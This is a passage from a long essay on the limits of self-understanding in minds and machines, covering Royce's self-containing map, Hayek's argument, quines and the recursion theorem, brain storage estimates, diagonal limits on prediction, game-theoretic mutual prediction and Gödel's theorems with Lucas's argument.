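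Philosophers such as Victoria McGeer reply that giving a reason is a commitment as well as a description of the past. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day. She therefore has a reason to act consistently with her explanation from then on, even if it was partly invented. Later choice blindness experiments offer some support. People who had accepted a switched photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again, and people who had defended a political view that was not originally theirs sometimes still held it a week later.

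Software that explains another program's decisions usually makes no such commitment. It typically varies the details of a case, records how the program's answer changes, and fits a simple rule to the results. If the rule uses a defendant's age but the program actually relies on ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records, the program will keep relying on ethnicity. A language model that explains its own answers is a harder case. But a person's commitment to a reason only helps to the extent that they can keep it, and a judge who doesn't know that a defendant's looks are influencing them can't correct for it by resolving to consider only the criminal record.

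A better reason to hold algorithms to a stricter standard is that we can do more about them. A company chose the secrecy that Loomis objected to, and a court or legislature could reverse that choice, but no court can order a judge to disclose the workings of his brain. One program may also decide thousands of cases and repeat the same mistake in all of them. But investigators can run a program on the same file a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, and find an influence that no explanation mentions. They can't do this with a judge, who would remember the file. It makes sense to require such tests of an algorithm, and a program that has passed them may deserve more trust than a judge with a persuasive explanation.

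These are reasons to treat people and machines differently when someone has to answer for a decision. They don't justify a double standard for judging which of them is thinking, because that would again compare a machine's mechanism with a person's reasons.

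## Whether a mind can hold a complete description of itself

People may know so little about the mechanism behind their thoughts only because brain science is young. But many suspect that even a finished science could not give a mind a full description of itself, the first of the four senses of understanding. According to a popular aphorism, if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't".

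O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited it to his father, the physicist Emerson M. Pugh, and dated it to about 1938. Nobody has found it in print before 1977, so the earlier date depends on the son's memory. People often credit it to others, including the biologist Lyall Watson and, according to Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes*, the mathematician Ian Stewart. Quotewise's *Emerson Pugh Quotes* mistakenly credits a different Pugh, an IBM engineer who was about nine in 1938.

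The aphorism assumes that a brain's power to understand can never catch up with the brain's own complexity, which is what a proof would have to establish.

### Royce's map

In 1899, the American philosopher Josiah Royce described a more precise version of the problem, which *Resemblance Made Absolutely Exact* (Peters, 2008) quotes. Suppose someone levels a piece of ground in England and draws on it an exact map of England, showing every natural and artificial marking. The map is now a marking on English ground, so it must include a picture of itself. That picture must include a smaller picture, and so on without end.

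Royce used this example to defend the idea of a completed infinity, although it seems to show that the map is impossible. Peters explains that Royce was drawing on the mathematics of Georg Cantor, who had shown that an infinite collection can be matched one to one with a part of itself. If you pair 1 with 1, 2 with 3, 3 with 5 and so on, every whole number gets its own odd number. In the same way, every point in England could have its own point on the map if the ground were infinitely divisible.

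Real ground is not infinitely divisible. England is roughly 600 kilometres long, so on a scale of 1 to 1,000 the map would be 600 metres long and the map inside it 60 centimetres. The fifth map would be 0.6 nanometres long, the width of a few atoms, and the series would have to stop there. Even the first map would be incomplete, because a small patch of ground has fewer atoms than the whole country and so can't hold a separate mark for every detail.

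Royce's mapmaker therefore has to make the map include itself and make it fit, and solving one of these problems may not solve the other.

### Hayek's argument

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek tried to prove that no mind can fully explain itself. According to *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015), he wrote the first version as a law student in 1920 and returned to it in 1945. He thought of the brain as an apparatus for classifying. In his theory, a nerve impulse amounts to a sensation, such as red, because of the other impulses it tends to set off, and past experience has formed those connections. The brain explains an event by combining such impulses into a model of it.

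Hayek argued that any classifying apparatus must be more complex than the things it classifies. If so, no mind could fully explain anything as complex as itself. He measured an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the apparatus classifies it, and the apparatus's complexity by the number of classes it must distinguish. An object classified under ten yes-or-no headings has a complexity of 10, but the apparatus must be able to respond differently to each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of answers. In his example, a machine that sorts objects by length needs a different response for each of many lengths, though each object has only one.

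He mistakenly compares one object with every object the apparatus might ever meet. A row of ten switches has ten yes-or-no properties, so its complexity as an object is 10. The same row has 1,024 possible settings, so its complexity as an apparatus for recording things is 1,024. It can record the setting of another row of ten switches perfectly. Likewise, a brain describing one particular brain would not need a separate response ready for every possible brain.

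Hayek also argued that a model has to represent how each part would behave in many situations, including ones that haven't arisen, and that a row of switches can't do this. But a rule can cover many situations without a separate entry for each. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described a universal computer with only seven internal states and four symbols that can simulate far more complicated machines.

Another of Hayek's examples is a calculating machine whose highest result is 999,999,999. He pointed out that it can perform more additions than it can count, since 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers add up to 999,999,999 alone. In all, it can perform 250,000,000,000,000,000 additions of two different numbers. That total has eighteen digits, twice as many as the display holds, but the machine could show it in two halves, which suggests that something too big to hold all at once may still be manageable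 in parts.

Hayek qualified his conclusion. He distinguished a detailed explanation from an "explanation of the principle", such as knowing how waves form on water without being able to predict the next wave. He believed we could explain the brain in this second way, and offered his book as an attempt to do so. He also thought people who knew the principle might build a machine that reproduced a brain's activity and predicted what it would do. His limit therefore applies only to a brain working without such a machine.

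His second argument resembles Royce's map. To explain completely how we picture the world, our picture would have to include a picture of itself, then a picture of that picture, and so on forever. He called the idea of the mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction". But programmers have written many programs that contain their own full text, which would be impossible if self-description led to an endless regress, as he argued.

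### A program that prints itself

The obvious way to write such a program, which is to quote its full text inside a print instruction, fails for Royce's reason. In the programming language Python, the instruction `print('hello')` puts the word "hello" on the screen. To print that instruction you would need `print("print('hello')")`, and to print this you would need a still longer program, because each program has to contain the text it prints as well as the instruction to print it.

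An English sentence can avoid the problem:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction will write out the whole of it, including the part in quotation marks. The same method works in Python:

```
a = "print('a =', repr(a)); print(a)"
print('a =', repr(a)); print(a)
```

The first line stores an exact copy of the second line as text, under the name `a`, without running it. The second line contains two instructions. The first instruction prints `a =` and then the stored text in quotation marks (`repr` adds the marks), which reproduces line 1. The second instruction prints the stored text without the marks, which reproduces line 2, so the output is the complete program.

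A quine is a program that prints its own complete source code without reading it from outside. Hofstadter named it after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In a two-line quine, line 1 contains a description of line 2 but not of itself. Line 2 prints that description twice, first in quotation marks to reproduce line 1, then plainly to reproduce line 2. Royce's mapmaker could similarly leave the map's own site undrawn and write there, "A copy of this sheet goes here, at 1 to 1,000." A reader could then draw as many of the smaller maps as they liked.

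Printing is only one of the things a program can do with its own text. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result, now called the recursion theorem. Write φₑ(x) for the result of running program e on input x, and let f be any function of two inputs that a program can compute. Then there is a program e such that, for every x,

φₑ(x) = f(e, x).

If a program could do a job when given a copy of its own code, then some program can do the same job without being given the copy. It could, for instance, count its own characters or search its own code for a particular error. A quine, which outputs its own code, is the case where f(e, x) = e.

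The proof uses the same trick. For any program p, let s(p) be the program that takes an input x and runs p on the pair (p, x), so that p receives its own text. Now let t be a program that takes a pair (p, x) and computes f(s(p), x). Let e be s(t). Running e on x means running t on (t, x), which gives f(s(t), x). This equals f(e, x) because e is s(t).

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea to design a machine that could build a copy of itself. One part builds whatever a tape describes, another copies tapes, and a third controls the other two. The tape describes all three parts but not itself. The machine first follows the tape to build a new set of parts, then copies the tape and attaches the copy. Living cells also use their DNA in two ways, following it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

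None of these examples is a mind, but they refute the claim that complete self-description is a contradiction. A defender of Hayek could object that a quine's text stays fixed, whereas memorising a description of your own brain would change the brain and make the description out of date. But the description could include a rule for working out what memorising it would change, much as line 2 of the quine supplies what line 1 leaves out. No regress arises when someone describes another person's brain, so for a mind studying its equal, the only question is whether it has room for the description.

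### How much a brain would have to store

A row of switches can record the setting of another row of the same length, but part of a row can't record every possible setting of the whole. Eleven switches have 2,048 settings and ten have only 1,024, so if ten of the eleven were used to record the setting of all eleven, some settings would have to share a record. Any finite memory that keeps some space for other purposes has this problem, and to that extent Hayek was right.

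The main things to record in a brain are its neurons and its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) gives the usual round figures of 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Nobody has counted them all. *On human nanoscale synaptome* describes the standard calculation, which multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each and halves the result, because every synapse belongs to two neurons. An average of 7,000 would give about 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Estimates vary because brains, regions within a brain, and counting methods differ.

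Describing a brain at one bit per synapse would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits. In 1950, Turing mentioned estimates of the brain's capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits and favoured the lower ones. *Artificial Stupidity* points out that one bit may be too few, since a synapse can have various strengths. A single bit also leaves out which neurons the synapse connects. Identifying one of 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons takes 37 bits, so listing the destination of each of 10¹⁵ synapses would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

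A person's memory seems to hold far less. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult has learned and retained around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, based partly on how fast people in experiments formed long-term memories and lost them. This is at least 100,000 times smaller than the number of synapses, but Landauer counted only what people can show that they remember, while synapses are also used for seeing, moving and finding memories. He suggested that people might be able to retrieve facts so flexibly because they have so much more hardware than stored information.

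Getting the description into memory would be slow as well. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in roughly 10⁹. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower figure counts only choices that affect the result of a task, such as which key a typist hits but not how hard. An expert typist hits about ten keys a second, and each letter of ordinary English carries only about one bit because the earlier letters make it partly predictable, so typing comes to about 10 bits a second.

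Zheng and Meister do not call this the speed of conscious thought, though others sometimes do. Discover's *The Information Entering Our Brains Dwarfs the Amount Coming Out* notes that the two avoided mentioning consciousness. The figure is also in dispute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives estimates of about 18 bits a second for text, 35 for speech and 52 for cognition. The table uses 10 bits a second, with no breaks for sleep.

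| What someone would have to take in | Bits | Time at 10 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| As much as Landauer thought an adult remembers | 10⁹ | 3 years |
| One bit per synapse, low count | 10¹⁴ | 320,000 years |
| One bit per synapse, high count | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million years |
| The destination of each synapse, high count | 4 × 10¹⁶ | more than 100 million years |

At 52 bits a second, the 3.2 million years would become about 600,000. The calculation is rough, because people may not be able to learn a list at the rate measured in typing and similar tasks. But at 10 bits a second, someone awake for sixteen hours a day over eighty years could take in less than 2 × 10¹⁰ bits. The estimate would therefore have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for even the low count to fit into a lifetime.

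Storing the description outside the mind removes the problem of space. A description of 10¹⁵ bits takes up 125 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. The reader would still be slow, but could look up one synapse without learning the rest.

### What compression can do

A description can be shorter than the thing it describes. *Cellular computation and cognition* considers a table with a row and a column for each of the 10¹⁰ neurons of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and one bit for every possible connection. The table would need 10²⁰ bits, nearly all of them zeros, because most pairs of neurons aren't directly connected. If the cortex has 10¹⁴ synapses, a list of only the existing connections would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 30,000 times shorter than the table, and the list contains enough information to rebuild the table exactly.

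Further compression depends on finding more regularities. Most long strings of bits have none. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few shorter strings to give each one a different description. A brain is far from random, since genes control much of its development and rule out many connections. But experience and chance also affect the wiring, and a short rule is unlikely to recover all their effects.

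Fitting even 10¹⁴ bits into Landauer's 10⁹ would require lossless compression by a factor of 100,000. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* assumes, conservatively, that the brain can compress ordinary knowledge by a factor of three. It also puts the brain's raw storage at 1,000 to 10,000 megabytes, well above Landauer's figure, but even after threefold compression the description would be hundreds of times too long to fit in 10,000 megabytes. Nobody knows how far a description of a human brain can be compressed, so these figures don't prove that people can't hold a complete list of their own synapses in their heads, but they make it very unlikely that anyone could.

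A more regular system could hold a complete description of itself. For example, a computer might have a billion memory positions, with a short program in the first thousand and 0 in all the others. Using the quine trick, the program could print its own text and then add that every other position is 0, so a thousand positions would be enough to describe the full billion exactly.

A description of the brain at every level of detail would have to go beyond the synapses to the position and motion of each molecule, including those that stored the description. *Does a label survive the loop?* gives a physical limit of 8 × 10⁶⁷ bits for a region the size of a brain. The real amount must be much smaller, but no short rule describes the jostling of warm molecules. No brain could hold such a description of itself. It also couldn't hold one of a one-gram pebble, which has more than 10²² atoms, yet people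 don't conclude from this that they can't understand pebbles.

A description of a mind that leaves out most of the detail would easily fit in that mind's memory. A thousand-page neuroscience textbook has perhaps three million characters, and at one bit per character its text comes to 0.3% of Landauer's estimate. It could cover how neurons signal, how synapses change with experience and which regions connect to which. This is much like what Hayek called an "explanation of the principle", and the arithmetic doesn't rule out a mind having one of itself.

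Hayek thought we could explain the principle by which mental processes work but could never fully explain even one of them, because each depends on its relations to all the others. But he wrote that explanations of principle and of detail differ only in degree, and useful explanations lie between the two. For example, each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, because that patch has no light-sensitive cells. Hayek could object that this doesn't explain seeing itself, but a person who knows the anatomy can close one eye, look at a mark on the wall and work out where a dot will vanish from view, without knowing the state of a single synapse.

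## Whether a mind can predict itself or an equal

Someone with a complete description of a mind might still be unable to predict what it will do next. Prediction is the second of the four senses of understanding, and mathematicians have proved limits on it. Most of the proofs use a diagonal argument, which constructs a system that does the opposite of whatever a given procedure predicts it will do.

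### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Suppose a program p reads a string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. It can use any method and take as long as it likes, provided that it always gives an answer. Now define a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on by the rule

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁…xₙ).

Each digit is the opposite of what p predicts from the earlier digits, so p is wrong at every step. For example, p might predict whichever digit has appeared more often so far, or 0 if they are tied.

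| Step | Digits so far | Prediction | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The result is 10101…, which a child could continue. A different program, which starts with 0 and then always predicts a change of digit, would predict every digit correctly after the first. The sequence 11111… defeats this second program, but the first program predicts it correctly from the second digit on. Combining the two programs would produce a third program, which some other sequence would defeat.

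Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the sequence need not be much more complicated than the predictor, p. The program that generates it contains p plus a few instructions to run p and reverse each prediction, so even if p is a million bits long, the generator is only slightly longer. Making p choose at random doesn't help much, because the generator can calculate p's probabilities and print the digit that p is less likely to predict, so p does no better than tossing a coin.

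### Halting and the cost of a powerful predictor

A predictor might try to avoid this by testing every possible program until it finds the one that generates the digits. But some programs get stuck and never print another digit, and the predictor wouldn't know which ones to stop waiting for. This is a form of the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. No program can solve it in every case, a result that goes back to a 1936 paper by Turing.

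The proof is another diagonal argument. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a program halts on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H cannot always be right.

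Legg found a partial solution. He measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and built a predictor for all sequences with a complexity of up to n bits. The predictor contains one extra fact, the number of programs of up to n bits that keep printing digits forever. It runs all programs of that size side by side until that many have printed enough digits, then predicts the next digit using one whose output matches the sequence so far. Eventually it stops making mistakes, though nobody can tell when it has made its last. It is only slightly longer than n bits, and Legg proved that no predictor much shorter than n bits can learn to predict all these sequences.

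So a predictor does not have to be vastly more complex than what it learns to predict. This is fairly encouraging for a mind that studies its equal, but there is no general method for finding the extra fact.

Legg also proved that people cannot recognise very powerful predictors by proof alone. Take any formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules, that proves no falsehoods. Suppose a program searches the system's proofs for one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence of up to n bits, and then prints that predictor. Apart from a fixed part, the program only has to contain the number n, which takes about ten bits when n is 1,000, so it would be a very short description of the predictor. But a predictor that powerful has no description much shorter than n bits, so for large enough n the search can never succeed. Legg thought this would happen once n was around 1,000.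 He concluded that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

The diagonal argument also applies to self-prediction. A program can use its own complete text, as a quine does, so it can run a predictor on itself and then do something other than what was predicted. This works even if the predictor is part of the program. A person who resolved to do the opposite of whatever they predicted they would do would also make their own predictions wrong, though very few people behave this way.

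### Predicting in time

A prediction is of little use if it arrives after the event. The time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, establishes that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Suppose f(n) and g(n) are ordinary limits on the number of steps a machine may take with an input of n symbols, and g(n) grows faster than f(n) log f(n). Then some yes-or-no problem can be solved within the limit g but not within the limit f. For example, some problems are solvable in n³ steps but not in n².

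The proof uses a program that takes the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text for up to f(n) steps, and gives the opposite answer. Any program that always finishes within f(n) steps will disagree with this one when the input is the faster program's own text. The logarithm allows for the extra work of running another program while counting its steps.

A mind that simulates its equal step by step has a similar problem. If the two run at the same speed, each simulated step takes at least one real step, and probably several. If each takes ten, predicting a one-minute decision would take ten minutes. The simulator would have to start at least nine minutes before the other mind did, and already know everything the other mind would see and hear. Simulating oneself is harder still, because the simulated mind would also be simulating itself.

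Some processes have shortcuts. If a machine switches a light on or off every second, anyone can work out whether it will be on after a million seconds without going through each one. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" for processes whose state after many steps cannot be found much faster than by running every step. His best-known candidate is Rule 30, in which each cell in a row turns black or white depending on its own colour and those of its neighbours. The rule is simple, but the middle cell seems to change colour at random. Wolfram could not prove that no shortcut exists, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question.

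Nobody has shown that human decisions are irreducible in this sense. Even if predicting the firing of every nerve cell required a full simulation, there could be simple ways to predict what a person will do. People can predict that a colleague will be at Monday's meeting without knowing anything about the colleague's nerve cells.

A predictor with far more time than its target can also succeed by brute force. Legg describes one that predicts the 21st digit of a sequence by trying about two million programs for about two million steps each, over four trillion steps in total. The number of steps roughly quadruples with each further digit. This method eventually predicts every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, but it takes much longer than producing the sequence does, so a predictor with only as much time as its target can't use it.

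### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no machine could fully predict its own future, even in a world that obeyed classical physics. The machine would need a complete description of its present state, but producing that description takes time and changes the state. Popper compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who after a year of writing his life story has got no further than its first day. Popper took this as an argument for indeterminism because he understood determinism as a claim about what can be predicted. If determinism only means that each state of the world fixes the next, his argument does not count against it, because a machine's next state might be fixed even if the machine had no time to calculate it.

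In 1960 Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, made a related argument about belief. Suppose a scientist examines your brain and predicts that you will choose tea. If believing something changes the brain, then believing the prediction would change the brain it was based on. The scientist could try to allow for this change, but MacKay replied that the new prediction would be correct only if you believed it, so you would not be mistaken to reject it.

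His reply is strongest for a forecast so detailed that it includes the state of your brain after you have heard it. It is weaker for a forecast of which drink you will choose, because someone who hates coffee will take the tea whatever they believe. A scientist who keeps the forecast secret could also be right.

Forecasts can sometimes allow for their own effects, and Herbert Simon showed how a pollster might do this. Suppose some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that a candidate's share of the vote will be 66% minus a fifth of the published forecast. If the pollster publishes 55%, the candidate gets 55%. But Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, pointed out that this method fails if the vote changes suddenly when the forecast crosses 50%. If the candidate gets 47% after a forecast of victory and 53% after a forecast of defeat, no published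 forecast of the winner can be right.

Scriven's main argument concerns someone whose strongest wish is to prove a predictor wrong. The predictor can keep the forecast secret, but this person has the same information and enough time to work it out herself. If the information implies that she will choose tea, she will discover this and choose coffee. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. The predictor can't avoid this by expecting her to do the opposite and reversing the forecast, because she can work out the reversal too. Scriven pointed out that a programmer could easily give a computer the same motive, so his argument isn't specific to people, despite its title.

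In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosophers David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a hidden premise in Scriven's argument. He assumed that the predictor and the person being predicted could both finish their calculations. To finish, each must do enough calculation to cover whatever the other calculates. If that requires each to do more than the other, they can't both finish. The predictor succeeds if he can do more calculation than the other person, and she can avoid being predicted if she can do more than he can.

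Lewis and Richardson agreed that for every predictor there could be a person it cannot predict. But they denied that any one person could be unpredictable to every predictor, unless she could calculate forever. Their answer fits the results about time. Something with enough of an advantage over a contrary person could in principle predict her, but her equal has no such advantage and would have to guess.

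### Observers inside the system they measure

Some limits come from being part of the thing one is trying to know. Thomas Breuer's *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, much as ten of eleven switches cannot record every setting of all eleven. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they involve chance. It concerns exact measurement of the present, not prediction, and an observer can still measure some properties of the whole system, such as the temperature of the room they are in.

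*Physical limits of inference* (David Wolpert, 2008) uses one definition to cover predicting, observing and remembering. An inference device is any part of the universe that has different possible settings and ends up with a yes-or-no answer. It infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity could have, some setting guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

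No device can infer everything. If you ask a device whether its answer to this very question will be "no", both possible answers are wrong. This is true however powerful the device is and however much it knows about the rest of the universe. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the entire future. Wolpert concluded that Laplace was wrong in a limited sense, because an intellect inside the universe could not answer every question about the future, even if the present completely determined it. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), he considered adding a second intellect, designed to answer the question that the first cannot. The two would then count as a single device, and there would be some other question that they could not answer together.

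Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot infer each other if any setting of one is compatible with any setting of the other. If they could, the first device could be set to give the same answer as the second, while the second was set to give the opposite answer to the first. Their answers would then have to be both the same and different. One device may still infer the other.

These results are about guaranteed success on every question. Wolpert wrote that the limits often don't matter, because people usually care about particular questions, and for any one quantity, some possible device can infer it.

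### Two minds that model each other

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If both could predict the other's choice perfectly, A would always match and B would always avoid matching, which is impossible. The players are in the same position as Wolpert's two devices. If the prize is one dollar, each player's best strategy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Each may then know the other's strategy exactly and still lose half the time.

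In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young asked whether players could at least learn each other's probabilities. In their version of the game, the loser buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fall. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

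A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. Suppose that after ten rounds B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127. Unless B's tastes make her indifferent between heads and tails at exactly that probability, she will prefer one and play it for certain. Ten rounds can go in only about a million ways, so, given her initial beliefs, B has at most about a million possible predictions. Her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that they make her indifferent at one of those predictions is zero. The same is true of A. Both therefore make definite choices, and at least one of them must have badly misjudged what the other would do.

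This reasoning assumes that players think only about the current round. Foster and Young proved that in some games, even if the players look ahead, at least one of them never learns to predict the other, whatever they believe at the start and however they learn. According to the published abstract, the predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

The proof applies only to players who react to the tiniest difference in value. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that players who choose almost optimally, and who drop a theory about their opponent when it fails a test, can learn to predict each other approximately correctly most of the time. Someone watching the game may also find regularities that the players can't use, such as a steady long-run proportion of heads.

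The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which means giving the opponent's actual strategy some probability, however small. This condition can be hard to meet. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a biased coin with an unknown bias. Each will respond to that belief with definite choices, so neither is tossing a coin, and each player's beliefs give the other's actual strategy no probability. If the players consider a wider range of strategies, their best responses may become more complicated and fall outside that range too.

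If two programs try to predict each other by running each other, neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) solves this with an imaginary device, an oracle that the programs can consult instead. The oracle reports whether a program's chance of printing 1 is above a given figure, even if that program also consults the oracle. If the chance exactly equals the figure, the oracle may answer at random.

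Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program's own chance of printing 1 is above 50%, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly only in that case. The oracle gets the program's probabilities right without predicting what it will print.

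In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein considered every strategy that a program could compute with the help of these oracles. If a player treats all these strategies as possible, its best response is also one of them, so its beliefs can include the truth about an opponent who reasons in the same way. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), makes clear that this works even when the other players are "of equal power".

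Foster and Young's result still stands. Their players' tastes come from a continuous range, so any one opponent has a probability of zero. The strategies in the 2016 solution form an infinite list, and a player can give each one a positive probability.

No ordinary computer could be a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses limit-computable versions, for which a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. The paper also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour, so the diagonal argument does not rule out every kind of self-prediction.

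*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe, which can help them cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program must each decide, without communicating, whether to give up a small reward to help the other. An agent has no reason to help if it treats the two decisions as unrelated, but if it is unsure what it will do and knows that the other is similar, it can treat its own decision as evidence about the other's. In theory, such agents can form consistent predictions of each other. However, the most powerful of them start by considering every possible program as an explanation of what they observe, which no real computer can do exactly.

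### Good predictions without perfect ones

None of these results prevents a mind from predicting its equal well most of the time. A diagonal argument needs a target that works out the prediction and then does something else, and few things do this. Very simple predictors can also succeed with complex targets. For example, if a sequence begins with a million random digits and continues with 0s forever, a predictor that always outputs 0 will be right about every digit after the first million.

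People are somewhat predictable even when they try not to be. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs built machines that played matching pennies by looking for patterns in their opponents' choices. The machines were far simpler than the people they played, but they won more often than they lost, because people are bad at choosing at random.

A mind can also predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, illustrates this with an imagined game between Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. A novice can only guess that the next move will be whatever looks best to a novice, and would guess the same for either player. But the novice can still be fairly sure that Kasparov will win, because he is the better player and wants to win, though this forecast would fail if he secretly wanted to lose. Under the chess rating system,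 a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. Anyone who could work out all of Kasparov's moves in advance could play as well as he does, but predicting his victory takes only some knowledge of his aims and his record.

A grandmaster can be confident that an equally strong grandmaster will beat a beginner, though she may not foresee the moves. If the two grandmasters play each other, each has an expected score of one half based on their ratings.

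## What Gödel's theorems say about knowing one's own mind

A mind that can't predict its equal's next thought may still be able to check whether that thought is right. Verifying results is the fourth sense of understanding, and its most famous limits come from two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Some writers argue that the theorems show that the human mind surpasses every machine, and others that they show that no mind can fully understand itself.

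### The two incompleteness theorems

The theorems apply to a formal system that meets three conditions. It must be consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. A program must be able to check whether something is a proof in the system, so that a computer could list everything the system proves. And the system must contain basic arithmetic, the usual laws for adding and multiplying whole numbers.

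According to the first theorem, every such system can prove neither some statement of arithmetic nor its negation. Gödel gave a code number to each formula and each sequence of formulas, so that "this sequence is a proof of that formula" becomes a statement about two numbers, which the system can express. He then used self-reference, much as a quine does, to build a sentence, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system".

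Suppose the system proves G. It can then confirm by arithmetic that this proof exists, so it also proves that G has a proof. That is the negation of G, so the system is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true. Showing that the system cannot prove the negation of G either takes a slightly stronger condition than consistency. J. B. Rosser avoided that condition in 1936 by replacing G with a more complicated sentence.

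The second theorem comes from writing out the argument about G as a proof inside the system. The system then proves "If this system is consistent, then G". If it also proved "This system is consistent", it would prove G, which no consistent system can do. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. An inconsistent system does, because anything follows from a contradiction. Given both p and "not p", we can infer "p or q" from p, and then q from "not p", whatever q is.

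*Provenly Unprovable* (Feferman, 2006) lists as a popular misconception the idea that there are mathematical truths nobody can ever prove. G has no proof in the original system, but anyone who adds an axiom stating that the original system is consistent can prove G in one step. The enlarged system then has an unprovable sentence of its own. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using a principle that ordinary arithmetic cannot prove.

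### Lucas and Penrose

J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, thought the first theorem proved "that minds cannot be explained as machines". His argument, in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), has five steps.

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent, there is a sentence G that it cannot produce.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
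4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
5. The same holds for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Turing had already answered a similar argument in 1950, writing that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines, since a cleverer one might answer correctly. Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat them all. Someone who thinks the mind is a machine has to name one machine, and Lucas would then find its G. Adding G to the machine's axioms only produces a different machine with a different unprovable sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding such sentences forever must follow a finite rule, and Lucas held that a mind could use that rule to find yet another sentence.

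Hofstadter doubted this in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Continuing past an infinite series of additions requires a way to name the stages that follow, and no single program can name them all. A person would have to keep inventing new ways of naming them, and Hofstadter thought anyone would eventually fail.

The third step of Lucas's argument has a more basic gap. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the machine is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. If the machine is supposed to model that person, they have to know that their own reasoning is consistent.

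Lucas conceded that "there is no absolute proof" of our own consistency. He argued that it is still reasonable to assert it, because we drop contradictions when we notice them and have to assume that we are consistent if we are to think at all. But someone determined to remove every contradiction can still miss some. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth*, quotes the logician Martin Davis, who pointed out that Frege, Curry, Church, Quine and Rosser had all proposed serious systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent. Each presumably thought his axioms were sound.

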